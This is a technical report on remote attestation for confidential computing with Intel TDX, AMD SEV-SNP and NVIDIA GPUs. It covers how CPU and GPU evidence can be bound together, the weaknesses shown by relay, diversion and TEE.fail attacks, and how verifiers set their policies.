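- **TCB version.** The Secure Processor reports the security versions of its own firmware and the CPU's microcode, both at launch and at present.
- **Chip identity.** This 64-byte field identifies the individual processor, although the host can configure the firmware to leave it blank.

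The Secure Processor normally signs with the versioned chip endorsement key, which it derives from the TCB version and a secret in the chip. A chip running old firmware can't derive the key for a newer version, so it can't sign reports as if it were up to date. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate signing key, which certifies the endorsement key. Cloud providers can instead use a key that AMD issues to the provider rather than to a particular chip. A report signed with that key proves that the CVM runs on one of the provider's genuine AMD processors, but doesn't identify which one.

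### Virtual TPMs

SEV-SNP has no equivalent of the TDX runtime registers, so software has to record everything that loads after launch. The usual solution is a virtual version of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs. A TPM keeps a set of registers that software can extend but not overwrite, and it signs their contents on request. Intel modeled the syntax of its TDX runtime registers on that of the TPM's registers.

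On a rented server, the cloud provider usually supplies the virtual TPM, which can be used even where the CPU has runtime registers. The TPM signs with its own key, so the relying party has to trust a third signer in addition to the CPU maker and NVIDIA. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for attestation results from Azure machines that combine TDX with NVIDIA GPUs. The format has separate parts for the TDX evidence, the guest and the GPU. The guest's part relies on the TPM to show which operating system started, whether secure boot was on, and whether anyone had enabled debugging.

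The value of this third signature depends on where the virtual TPM runs. If it runs on the host, the operator controls it and could make it sign false values. Azure's confidential machines run it inside the CVM, in a layer of Microsoft software with more privilege than the customer's operating system. The CPU's launch measurement covers this layer, so the operator can't replace it unnoticed, although the customer still has to trust Microsoft's code. Microsoft's layer also requests the hardware report and fills the report data field with a hash that covers the virtual TPM's key, so the customer can't write 64 bytes directly into that field.

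### The GPU report

To collect the GPU evidence, a program in the CVM calls NVIDIA's management library with a 32-byte nonce. The driver forwards the request to the GPU and returns a certificate chain and a signed report. According to Intel's documentation, the Trust Authority client repeats this for every supported GPU it finds and puts the results in a list. In Intel's sample result for two GPUs, the entries share a nonce but have different device identifiers.

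Gu and colleagues found that, besides the nonce, an H100 report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. CENSUS lists the firmware stored on the card, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads at startup. Neither source mentions the programs that the guest later runs on the GPU. An auditor has to use the CVM's evidence to find out which training code ran.

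The second part identifies the driver and firmware versions, which a verifier needs to find the right reference values. The driver version doesn't prove that the driver is unmodified. CENSUS points out that the GPU measures the firmware the driver gives it, not the driver itself. A modified driver could load genuine firmware, and the GPU would still produce a valid report while the driver interfered with the encrypted session. Only the CPU side can rule this out, for example through a runtime register that covers the kernel and its drivers. The report also omits whether the guest has set the GPU to its ready state, so a relying party can't tell from it whether the GPU is accepting work.

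NVIDIA's certificate chain begins with the device identity key that it fuses into each GPU. The GPU doesn't sign reports with this key. At startup, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report. Gu and colleagues traced the full chain through five certificates:

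| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The key that signed the report belongs to this GPU |
| Device identity | GPU | NVIDIA made this particular GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | NVIDIA authorized the issuer of the device identity |
| Model | Driver | The provisioner belongs to NVIDIA's chain for this GPU model |
| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | The whole chain leads back to NVIDIA |

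The substitution in the last row prevents a compromised driver from supplying a false root and matching certificates. The other four don't need this protection because a forged one would fail the signature check.

A GPU can provide evidence when a CVM requests it. Kostal and colleagues note that it can also respond out of band, through a channel outside the CVM, when an operator wants to check its infrastructure. Their format therefore includes the purpose of each appraisal, so that a relying party can reject a result produced for a different purpose.

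### The three reports compared

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Quoting enclave on the host | AMD Secure Processor | The GPU |
| Signing key | Attestation key certified by the platform's PCK | Key derived from a chip secret and the TCB version, or a key issued to the cloud provider | Key derived from a fused secret and firmware measurements |
| Root | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
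| Measured at startup | CVM's initial memory, TDX module | CVM's initial memory and processor state | GPU firmware and configuration |
| Recorded later | Whatever the guest adds to four registers | Nothing without a virtual TPM | No register for the guest to use |
| Space for caller's data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 32-byte nonce |
| Unique identity | The server platform | The processor, unless the host hides it | The GPU |

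The identities in the last row differ in scope. AMD's identifies a single processor, while Intel's PCK certificate covers all the processors in a server. The owner of an Intel server has to register the platform again after adding or swapping a processor. None of the three identifies the other chips in the machine. A TDX quote has no built-in field for the attached GPUs, and a GPU report has none for the CPU.

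Software can fill this gap with the caller's data, but the GPU has much less room for such data. Intel's client has a general interface for collecting evidence that accepts a nonce and user data. Intel leaves the user data empty in its GPU examples, and the nonce is the only value from the caller in the resulting claims. The structure that Gu and colleagues describe also has no free field, since the GPU generates the measurement records and the version block. These sources suggest that the guest can add only the nonce to a GPU report.

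The GPU doesn't check that the nonce is random. The nonce is 32 bytes, the size of a SHA-256 hash, so a guest that chooses it can set it to a hash of other data, such as a public key or part of the CPU's evidence. If the verifier chooses the nonce, the guest has no space left in the GPU report, and any link between the GPU and CPU reports has to go in the 64 bytes that the guest can fill in the CPU report.

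## Binding the CPU and GPU evidence together

Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't show that the CVM uses that GPU, so an operator with two servers can send the CPU report from one and the GPU report from the other. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines CPU evidence with TPM evidence and considers a similar attack, in which someone impersonates a component or joins fabricated reports. Mixing reports from two servers is easier because the attacker doesn't have to fabricate anything.

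### A worked example

This example involves the verifier's machine and two servers, A and B, that belong to the same operator. Server A runs a CVM with software that the company has approved, but its GPU has confidential mode switched off. Server B has a GPU in confidential mode. The software in A's CVM supplies a CPU report on request but never checks the GPU. Instead, a program on A's host, which the operator controls, supplies the GPU evidence.

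1. The verifier sends server A a nonce, n.
2. The CVM on A puts n in its report data and gets a signed CPU report.
3. A's host program forwards n to server B.
4. A program in a CVM on B requests a report from B's GPU with n as the nonce, then sends the report and its certificates to A.
5. A's host program sends both reports to the verifier.
6. The verifier finds every signature, measurement and nonce correct, so the company releases the key.
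7. The CVM on A decrypts the weights and loads them onto A's own GPU, where the operator can read them.

A developer could deceive an auditor in the same way, by training on A while B's GPU supplies the evidence.

### One nonce in both reports

The example already includes the simplest attempt at binding, which is to put the same nonce n in both reports. This proves that both chips signed after the verifier chose n, but not that they are in the same machine, because B's GPU signs any nonce its driver passes on.

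Attestation services have to allow for delays, so they can't easily impose a deadline strict enough that it might make it harder to fetch a report from a distant GPU. Intel warns that its nonce may expire if NVIDIA's service is very slow, and advises customers to build in retries. A nonce that normally outlasts a call to NVIDIA's service leaves plenty of time to query a GPU in the next rack or in another city.

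### A hash of the GPU evidence in the CPU report

The guest can also put a hash of the GPU evidence in the CPU's report data. For a server with k GPUs, one way to compute it is

H = SHA384(E₁ || C₁ || … || Eₖ || Cₖ)

D = SHA512(n || H || K)

where

- n is the verifier's nonce,
- Eᵢ is the signed report from GPU number i,
- Cᵢ is that GPU's certificate chain,
- K is a public key that the guest generated to receive secrets, and
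- D is the result, whose 64 bytes exactly fill the report data field.

The guest has to join the values in a fixed order and prefix each one with its length. Otherwise, two different sets of reports could produce the same string.

The verifier recomputes the hash D from the evidence it received and compares it with the value in the CPU report. If the operator replaced, added or removed a GPU report after the guest computed D, the values won't match. A match proves that software in the CVM had exactly these GPU reports when it requested the CPU report.

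That may not be enough to stop the attack. If A's host program hands B's report to the CVM and the guest hashes it without checking where it came from, D matches and the company releases the key. The hash identifies the evidence the guest received, but the verifier still has to trust the guest to get that evidence from its own GPU.

The guest can make borrowing harder by passing the GPU SHA256(n || K) instead of n. The hash fits the GPU's 32-byte nonce, and the verifier can recompute it. An honest CVM on someone else's server would use its own key in this hash, so its GPU evidence would be useless to the attacker. The change does not stop the operator in the example, who owns B and can make its GPU sign any value.

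### A check inside the CVM

The guest can avoid relying on the host by checking the GPU itself. It opens its own SPDM session, requests a report with a nonce it chose, and verifies the GPU's certificates, firmware and confidential mode. If any check fails, it stops before asking for the model's key. The CPU report contains measurements of the software that does all this, so the verifier can confirm that the guest would have stopped if the GPU had failed a check.

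In the example, the guest on A would find its GPU in ordinary mode and stop. Removing the check would change the software's measurement. The operator could also try to pass the guest's SPDM messages to B's GPU, since the host controls the bus. The guest would then share its session keys with B's GPU, and neither the host nor A's GPU could decrypt the weights. This would not harm the company, because the work would have moved to another protected GPU.

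This depends on the guest software confirming that the GPU that signed the report is also the one at the other end of the session, and treating a failure as final. A program that logs the error and continues may still have the expected measurement, because the measurement identifies the program but doesn't show whether its checks passed. On TDX, the guest can add the outcome to a runtime register so that the verifier sees it. A replacement GPU won't have the session keys, so the guest must open a new session and repeat the check before using it.

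The verifier also needs reference values for everything involved, including the driver. If it checks only the CVM's firmware, the operator can replace the program that checks the GPU. Combining the full check with the hash in D lets an auditor examine the GPU reports instead of relying entirely on the guest's decision.

### A record of the link itself

CPU-signed evidence could also describe the connection to the GPU directly. With a staging buffer, the guest could hash the GPU's attestation public key together with a value from the SPDM session between guest and GPU, and put the result in the report data. Kostal and colleagues include the key as an optional item in the GPU part of their attestation result, so the verifier could match it to the GPU report. But guest software would supply the value, so the verifier would still have to check that software's measurements.

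TDISP could remove this dependence on the guest because the CPU's security manager tracks the device. If the CPU report included the device's identity and state, the verifier would have evidence from the CPU's firmware that this CVM had accepted this GPU. In the example, the report would show that A's CVM had accepted no GPU, whatever evidence the host fetched from B. Today's TDX quotes have no field for this, and Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still use staging buffers.

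*Composite Enclaves* (2020), published before confidential GPUs went on sale, describes a design that comes close to binding the two sides' evidence. A program in a TEE shares a region of memory with a specialized device, and both sides' reports contain that region's physical address. A verifier can match the addresses to see that the two are connected. Matching addresses alone would not expose the swap in the example, because servers A and B both have memory at the same addresses. The verifier would also need proof that both reports refer to the same machine's memory.

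### If the CPU report is false

None of these methods works if the attacker can forge a CPU report. The attacker can compute D from a borrowed GPU report and write it into the report data. To defeat the check inside the CVM, the attacker can copy the approved software's measurements into the forged report without running that software. The attacker can also insert a session key or a TDISP state, because they fill in every field of the report.

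A better GPU report would offer limited protection because the GPU doesn't verify the CVM. Even if the GPU signed a full record of the session, an attacker with a forged CPU report could open a session with a genuine GPU and get a valid signature. The attacker would then hold the traffic keys and could read everything the company sent.

### TEE.fail: one forged report and one borrowed

Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated this in *TEE.fail*. They extracted a provisioning certification key (PCK) from a server with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status by observing its memory traffic with equipment that cost less than $1,000. With the key, they could sign TDX reports with any contents they liked, on a machine with no TEE protection. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

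The attack on TDX targeted DStack, a kit from Phala Network for running packaged applications inside TDX. The forged reports broke TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on it. The GPU attacks targeted a front end for a language model and a tool that hosts Jupyter notebooks, which are interactive programming documents. In both cases, the workload passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

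This undermines the idea that an attacker has to break two vendors' keys to fake a whole server. Chuang and colleagues did it with one stolen Intel key and access to a GPU that worked as NVIDIA intended. Hashing the GPU evidence into the CPU report would not have stopped them, because they also controlled the hash. They had physical access to an Intel server, so their demonstration doesn't show that a remote attacker or an administrator with only software access could do the same. DStack's users still have reason to worry, because networks of this kind often accept servers from anyone who presents a valid attestation.

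Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report no reply from NVIDIA and no NVIDIA fix for the borrowed report. Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption of current processors with a microcode update, so they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Some operators of TEE networks have responded by checking where the hardware is. One approach is to require proof that a server is in a secure cloud data center. A stricter one is to accept only CPUs on a list of those known to be in safe places, so a key stolen from any other machine is useless. Someone the relying party trusts could extend that list to record which GPUs belong to which CPU. The relying party would then reject a report from A's CPU paired with one from B's GPU, even though both were genuine.

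*Proof of Cloud* (2025) automates part of the location check. Cloud providers can often identify their machines by their TPMs, and the method uses this to show that a CVM's report and a TPM's report come from the same physical chassis. The relying party has to trust the provider to issue certificates honestly, but does not have to trust it with the CVM's data. The method ties the CPU to a known machine, but one of the other methods would still be needed to tie the GPU to the CPU.

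All of these checks suit a company that rents from a large cloud provider better than they suit an auditor. The party the auditor suspects may own the building, and then its word about where the hardware is adds no assurance. The auditor would need the servers to be in a third party's data center or would need to inspect them in person.

### What deployed systems do

Intel's client collects the CPU and GPU evidence independently. In its Go version, the application passes the verifier's nonce to the GPU adapter, which requests a report from each GPU. If a request covers only GPUs, the adapter generates a 32-byte nonce itself. A program on another server that receives the verifier's nonce can convert it into the GPU's format by whatever method the client uses, so this step proves only that the GPU evidence is fresh.

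According to Intel's documentation, the GPU may be on a remote server, as long as its driver runs there too. Intel's guide to the Go client lists a function that gets evidence from a remote GPU attester. A result that covers a CPU and a GPU therefore doesn't imply that they share a machine.

An application can add the missing hash. According to the documentation for Intel's Java client, an application may supply its own data with the CPU evidence, and the resulting token contains a SHA-512 hash of the nonce and that data. A developer who supplies H, or a hash of H and K, gets nearly the same formula as D. The relying party then has to recompute the hash, and the guest still has to check where the GPU evidence came from.

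*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that does this by default. Its software combines the NVIDIA report with details of the server and embeds them in the user data field of the TDX quote. The field holds only 64 bytes, much less than a GPU report, so the software presumably stores a hash. If attestation fails at boot, the CVM doesn't launch and its disk stays encrypted. The network also requires all later attestation requests for a CVM to come from the same IP address. This makes it harder to copy the disk to another server, but an operator who can forward traffic through the original address could get around it.

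Chutes, a service that runs AI workloads on servers belonging to independent operators, publishes its whole stack as open source. Agar, in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, explains that each CVM starts from a small boot program whose measurement is stored in the TDX runtime registers. The program can decrypt the disk only after Chutes has checked the attestation and released the passphrase. Chutes checks the server again when it joins the network. Every workload must then separately attest that it is running in the intended CVM with the intended GPUs.

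These repeated checks address the substitution more directly than a single check at boot, because an operator who changes the GPUs can't rely on an old approval. Chutes publishes the register values and GPU configurations it accepts, so users can compare them with live evidence. Users can't yet confirm that the running software matches the published source code, because Agar's team is still working on reproducible builds. These would let anyone compile the source and get an identical program. The registers don't yet cover everything that runs inside the CVM, and for now Chutes relies on signatures to keep unapproved programs out.

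C8s, a system for running confidential workloads on server clusters, puts the CPU's and GPU's evidence in one report and has a central service verify them together. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, call the CPU the trust anchor for this arrangement. They assume that whoever houses the server won't attack it physically, which they say excludes attacks such as TEE.fail. In the cloud, that party is usually also the company whose hypervisor C8s is meant to guard against, so users have to trust the company's technicians even though they distrust its administrators.

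### The claim that all parts are bound

A verifier could use a standard attestation result to tell the relying party whether it had established the link. The draft format by Kostal and colleagues has a claim for this, `ear_all_submods_bound`, whose value is "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether all the components in the result are provably bound to each other. In the introduction, they treat this check as essential because a relying party should release secrets only after the verifier has established that every component is bound and trusted.

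But the claim is optional, and the draft doesn't specify how a verifier should determine its value. It doesn't require a shared nonce, a hash of the GPU evidence or a check by measured guest software. Two verifiers could apply very different tests and both report "true".

The draft's sample result doesn't settle the matter. It gives the value as "true" for a GPU that uses a staging buffer, a setup in which the CPU's firmware has no record of the link to report. The TDX part contains a full 64 bytes of report data, which might include a hash of the GPU evidence, but the draft gives no formula for checking this. The sample also seems to combine data from more than one machine. Its encoded model name decodes to GH100, the Hopper chip, while the matching firmware measurements are for GB100, the Blackwell chip. The sample only illustrates the format, so the mismatch isn't evidence of a faulty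 verifier, but it does show that "true" means little without a defined test.

Even a well-founded "true" applies only to the moment when the verifier collected the evidence. Kostal and colleagues assume that the GPUs stay the same for the CVM's lifetime and require the system to block attempts to plug in a new one. A relying party should find out which test the verifier uses and what happens if a GPU changes.

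### Relay attacks on the network connection

A company with properly bound evidence must still make sure its data goes to the machine that produced that evidence. Most online services secure their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). In the opening handshake, the client and server agree on encryption keys, and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the connection, with the company as the client and the CVM as the server.

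In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the company and the CVM. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) outlines the simplest version. The company connects to the attacker and sends a nonce. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine CVM, receives genuine evidence that contains it, and returns that evidence to the company. The company accepts the evidence and encrypts its data with keys it shares with the attacker. This is the GPU substitution applied to a whole server, and it requires neither physical access nor a stolen attestation key.

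The usual defense is to put a value from the connection into the report data. To test seven such values, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The goal was that for any evidence ev,

client accepts (ev, x) and server issues (ev, y) ⟹ x = y

where x and y are the secrets that the client and the genuine server each hold for their connection. If x and y can differ, an attacker can come between them. The test has three levels, depending on which secret x and y stand for. Level 1 is the shared secret from the initial key exchange, level 2 is the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and level 3 is the key that encrypts the company's data afterward. Only level 3 protects a prompt or a model's decryption key sent over the connection.

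| Value in the evidence | Used by | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | No product named | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message | No product named | 1 |
| Server's public key | No product named | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | None |
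| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft IETF standard | 1 |

All seven failed to prevent relay attacks, largely because the CVM has to produce its evidence before the key for the company's data exists. The evidence is sent during the handshake, but the key depends on the whole handshake up to the server's final message. Sardar and colleagues conclude that evidence sent during the handshake may never reach level 3 without further assumptions.

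The server's public key is a more debatable case. If the matching private key never leaves the CVM, an attacker can't complete a connection with it. The attack in the model works if someone else has the private key, either because an operator supplied it from outside or because a software flaw leaked it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) classifies methods that bind the server's certificate as robust and those that bind only a nonce as weak. The disagreement is mostly about whether to assume the private key stays secret. A company that has reviewed the CVM's software can check that the software generates the key inside the CVM and never exports it, but an ordinary user of a chat service usually can't.

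The findings led to a published vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* confirms that its product is affected. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July 2026, and Privasys acknowledged the problem in its versions of two TLS libraries. The same month, the Consortium archived its prototype and the draft standard was withdrawn by its authors. Sardar and colleagues expect about ten more vulnerabilities in this kind of protocol, some of them critical, though the scores are still under review.

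They also compare the score with those of other attacks on TEEs and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is less informative than it seems because TEE.fail has no score. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the findings but objects to headlines about a broken trust mechanism. Anjuna argues that the flaw is in one way of building the protocol, not in the hardware or in remote attestation. This is a fair description of relay attacks, which a better protocol could prevent.

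### Diversion to another machine

Diversion attacks are harder to prevent by changing the protocol alone. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world. The attacker redirects a connection meant for a particular provider to the compromised machine, which presents evidence signed with the stolen key. A PCK of the kind Chuang and colleagues extracted would let an attacker create such evidence.

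*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports diversion attacks in Intel's RA-TLS and in the since-withdrawn IETF draft. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate, so the client learns what hardware and software the server claims to have but not whose server it is. Requiring both the evidence and an ordinary certificate would force an attacker to steal or forge both, but it would not stop relay attacks. When Sardar and colleagues tested the seven values, they started from a model in which they had already fixed diversion.

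### Proposed repairs

To counter relay attacks, Sardar and colleagues recommend finishing the TLS handshake before requesting attestation. Both sides then have the final keys, so the evidence can include a value derived from them. They believe this can reach level 3, but they don't give a proof comparable to their formal results against the other methods. Their own improved mechanism for attestation during the handshake reaches level 2. The IETF is also considering drafts that combine the two approaches. Sardar and colleagues oppose these drafts because they think the combination adds complexity without improving security.

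*TEE Anchor* instead proves which organization owns the machine. This addresses both attacks if the organization is trustworthy and keeps intruders away from its hardware. A diverted connection would fail the check because it would end at a server the organization doesn't own.

A company that only needs to deliver a decryption key can encrypt it to K, the public key in the CPU report, instead of relying on the connection. A relaying attacker then receives only ciphertext. Kostal and colleagues' format can include a public key like K in the attestation result. Encrypting to K protects the decryption key only if the guest keeps K's private half inside the CVM and the CPU report is genuine, because an attacker who can forge the report can replace K with their own key.

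## Verifying the combined evidence and setting a policy

The verifier receives a CPU report, a report from each GPU, their certificates and usually the guest's event log. It appraises each chip separately, then combines the verdicts. It starts with the certificates, because a measurement can't be trusted until the verifier has confirmed that a genuine chip signed it.

### Certificates and revocation

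The verifier follows each certificate chain to its own stored copy of the maker's root certificate. It also checks whether the maker has revoked any certificate in the chain, for example after someone extracted a chip's key. Intel publishes signed revocation lists. A client that verifies TDX quotes without Intel's verification service, as CENSUS did in one of its tests, downloads these lists along with the platform's certificates and Intel's table of firmware levels. NVIDIA runs a live service that uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to report a certificate as good, revoked or unknown. A stored list works offline but misses any revocation since the download, while a live query can catch recent revocations but fails if the service is unreachable.

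NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the reference for the fields in NVIDIA's attestation results, includes a check that the OCSP response contains the verifier's nonce, so an attacker can't replay an old "good" response. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the result. The reference doesn't specify whether a GPU with this warning still passes, so a cautious policy rejects it.

Each GPU needs three certificate chains, because NVIDIA signs the reference values as well as the GPU's identity. One chain covers the report, one the reference values for the driver, and one the reference values for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. In a sample token from Intel, the report's certificates are valid until the year 9999, but the certificates for the VBIOS values expire in October 2027 and those for the driver values in December 2027. If the certificate for a set of reference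 values has expired, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to update to a newer version. A server could therefore start failing attestation in October 2027 even if nothing on it has changed. An auditor who may need to recheck evidence years later should keep the reference values and certificate answers from the day of the original check.

### Signatures and nonces

The verifier then checks each report's signature with the key in its certificate. For a GPU, it also compares the firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report, because the signing key depends on the firmware.

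NVIDIA's results have a field that shows whether the nonce in the report matches the one given to the GPU, but the field is true even if an attacker chose that nonce. The relying party therefore has to compare the nonce in the evidence with the one it sent, or with the value it expects the guest to derive from its own nonce. Intel advises against using the nonce field in stored policies, presumably because the value changes with every request, so this comparison belongs in the relying party's own code.

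### Measurements and firmware levels

NVIDIA publishes reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). Anyone can download them from a public service, which the IETF wiki describes. The verifier takes the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's report, fetches the two matching RIMs and compares their values with the measurements. It also checks that the two files don't both set a value for the same measurement.

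The CVM's reference values come from several sources, including the cloud provider for its virtual firmware and the company for its own software image. According to release notes from Intel (2025), Intel Trust Authority can now fill in the launch measurements for Google's TDX machines and keep them up to date, so the company doesn't have to edit its policy whenever Google changes its firmware. However, this means that Google supplies the value used to check its own machine, even though the verifier is independent of Google.

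A matching measurement can still belong to old firmware with known vulnerabilities, and the three makers handle this differently. Intel publishes a table of security version numbers, which the verifier uses to give the platform a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate" and to list the security advisories that led to it. A verifier with an old table could rate a platform as current after Intel had published newer fixes, so the relying party should also set a minimum version for the table. For AMD, the policy itself has to set a minimum for each version number in the report. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate used to sign a RIM, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for the Python tools treats a revoked driver or VBIOS as no longer usable.

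Even an "UpToDate" status means only that the platform has the fixes Intel has published. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a server with that status.

### Who runs the verifier

When Intel Trust Authority forwards GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), it verifies the signature on NVIDIA's response and copies the response into its own signed token. Intel's alternative to NRAS, the local GPU verifier, runs within Intel's service rather than the customer's environment, so the company that holds the key still relies on Intel to verify both the CPU and the GPU.

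| Arrangement | Who checks the CPU | Who checks the GPUs | What must be online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority, default | Intel | NVIDIA | Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services |
| Intel Trust Authority, local GPU verifier | Intel | Intel | Intel's service and NVIDIA's sources of RIMs and certificate status |
| Azure guest attestation | Microsoft | A separate GPU verifier | Microsoft's service and whatever the GPU verifier needs |
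| Trustee run by the relying party, default | Relying party | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's verification service |
| Relying party's own verifier for both chips | Relying party | Relying party | NVIDIA's sources of RIMs and certificate status, unless the verifier has copies |

In every row, the relying party also has to trust the makers of the chips. The last two rows assume that the verifier has stored the CPU maker's certificates and revocation lists. Without them, it also needs a connection to Intel or AMD.

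A cloud provider's verifier is convenient but gives little protection against the provider. Microsoft uses one design for AMD and Intel machines on Azure, in which the guest collects evidence from its virtual TPM and sends it to a service such as Microsoft Azure Attestation. Microsoft's verdict may be enough for a customer who wants protection from a dishonest administrator, but one who wants protection from Microsoft itself needs another verifier. Intel offers its verification service to Google Cloud customers so that the company running the platform isn't also the one verifying it.

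A relying party can also run Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker for AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee's three services: one checks the evidence, one stores the reference values, and one releases keys if the policy allows. By default, Trustee releases nothing without valid evidence from a TEE. According to NVIDIA's installation guide, Trustee still sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's own verification service, NRAS, unless the user configures it otherwise.

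NVIDIA recommends relying on its remote service, NRAS. *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* claims that NRAS provides the highest level of security, and NVIDIA's *Introduction* adds that it runs in an attested enclave. The claim makes sense if NRAS is compared with the design in *Attestation using Local Verifier*, where one program on the GPU's server both collects and evaluates the evidence. It is weaker if NRAS is compared with a verifier on the relying party's own machine, which the operator can't access.

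NRAS also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, which an AI developer may not want to share. NVIDIA learns less if the developer uses a local verifier, but each OCSP query still identifies the certificate being checked. For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores RIMs and certificate status on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

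NVIDIA's accounts differ on what NRAS covers. A 2026 NVIDIA blog post says the service checks the GPU report combined with the measurements from AMD or Intel. But *GPU Claims* lists no CPU fields, and Intel's service checks the CPU evidence itself. A relying party shouldn't treat an NVIDIA token as proof that anyone has verified the CPU.

### AMD hosts

Intel's service is a poor fit for AMD hosts. In May 2025, Intel added preview support for SEV-SNP on Azure in a pilot environment, and its June 2026 guide to GPU attestation describes the composite check only for TDX. A company with an AMD host is more likely to combine Azure's verifier with NVIDIA's, or to use Trustee.

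NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives the example of a Dell server with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. It sets a minimum SEV-SNP firmware version and requires the hash of the guest image to be registered in the reference value service before the broker may release production keys. Anyone who can write to that service can make any image pass, so the company should control it rather than the operator, who could otherwise approve its own software.

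### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

CENSUS published its test of TDX and H100 GPUs in April 2025, using early-access machines on Google Cloud. Intel's composite method didn't work there because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS joined the two checks by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce. A program in the CVM generates a key pair and a certificate, then puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the CPU's report data.
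2. The client verifies the quote and compares the measurements of the TDX module, the firmware and the guest with known values. It also checks the nonce and the certificate hash.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses the same certificate.
4. The program in the CVM chooses a second nonce for the GPU. It confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and ready for work, and that development mode is off. It then gets a token from NRAS.
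5. The client checks the token against a policy and uploads its workload over the same connection.

This procedure ties the GPU to the CPU through a check inside the CVM. The client doesn't choose the GPU's nonce, so it relies on the CVM's software to prove that the GPU report is fresh. The client's measurements must therefore cover that software. CENSUS installed the GPU driver with a script at first boot, after the measured kernel had started, so the boot measurements alone wouldn't cover the driver. CENSUS recommends Linux features that measure files as they load or verify the whole disk.

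CENSUS found that the core checks worked, but it ran into several practical problems. The H100 can be divided into isolated parts for different customers, but the command to turn this on returned "Not Supported", and CENSUS couldn't determine why. The guest's kernel also crashed with an NVIDIA driver newer than the one the deployment guide specified, so a policy that always requires the latest driver could take a working server offline.

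CENSUS also found a bug in Intel Trust Authority, which it reported to Intel and describes as non-malicious. CENSUS advises clients to compare each token with the original quote, because otherwise they are trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware. Intel states in its 2026 documentation that GPU attestation works with certain cloud providers but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether the compatibility problem on Google Cloud remains.

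### Outages and false alarms

In Intel's default arrangement, the relying party gets a token only after both the CPU and GPU checks finish. If NRAS is down or too slow, Intel returns an error even when the CPU evidence is valid. If the nonce expires during a delay, the guest has to collect new evidence with a new nonce. Intel recommends including an NVIDIA API key with each request, since NVIDIA doesn't guarantee a level of service for requests without one and may limit their number. NVIDIA has told customers to prepare for mandatory keys.

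A policy that accepts the CPU result alone while the GPU service is down can let the operator skip the GPU check whenever it wants. The host controls the CVM's network connection, so if the GPU verifier runs inside the CVM, the operator can cause an outage by blocking the verifier's traffic.

Some genuine GPUs fail attestation for harmless reasons. NVIDIA repairs certain Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the GPU's measurements. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognize the change, so a repaired GPU fails attestation as if someone had tampered with it. Until the operator installs the newer driver NVIDIA recommends, the relying party can't tell a repair from an attack from the failed comparison alone, and should withhold the key.

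### Two sample tokens

A verifier usually returns its result as a JSON Web Token, a signed text file of named fields called claims. Intel and the IETF draft by Kostal and colleagues each provide a sample token that covers a TDX machine and Blackwell GPUs. In both samples, the summary claims look better than the detailed claims.

| | Intel's sample | Sample by Kostal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
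| Verdict on the whole server | None | "affirming" |
| CPU firmware status | "OutOfDate", six advisories | "OutOfDate", two advisories |
| Date of that firmware level | 14 May 2025 | 14 May 2025 |
| GPU measurements | All match | Two groups match, two have no reference value |
| CPU and GPU bound together | No claim | "true" |
| Lifetime | 300 seconds | 8 hours |

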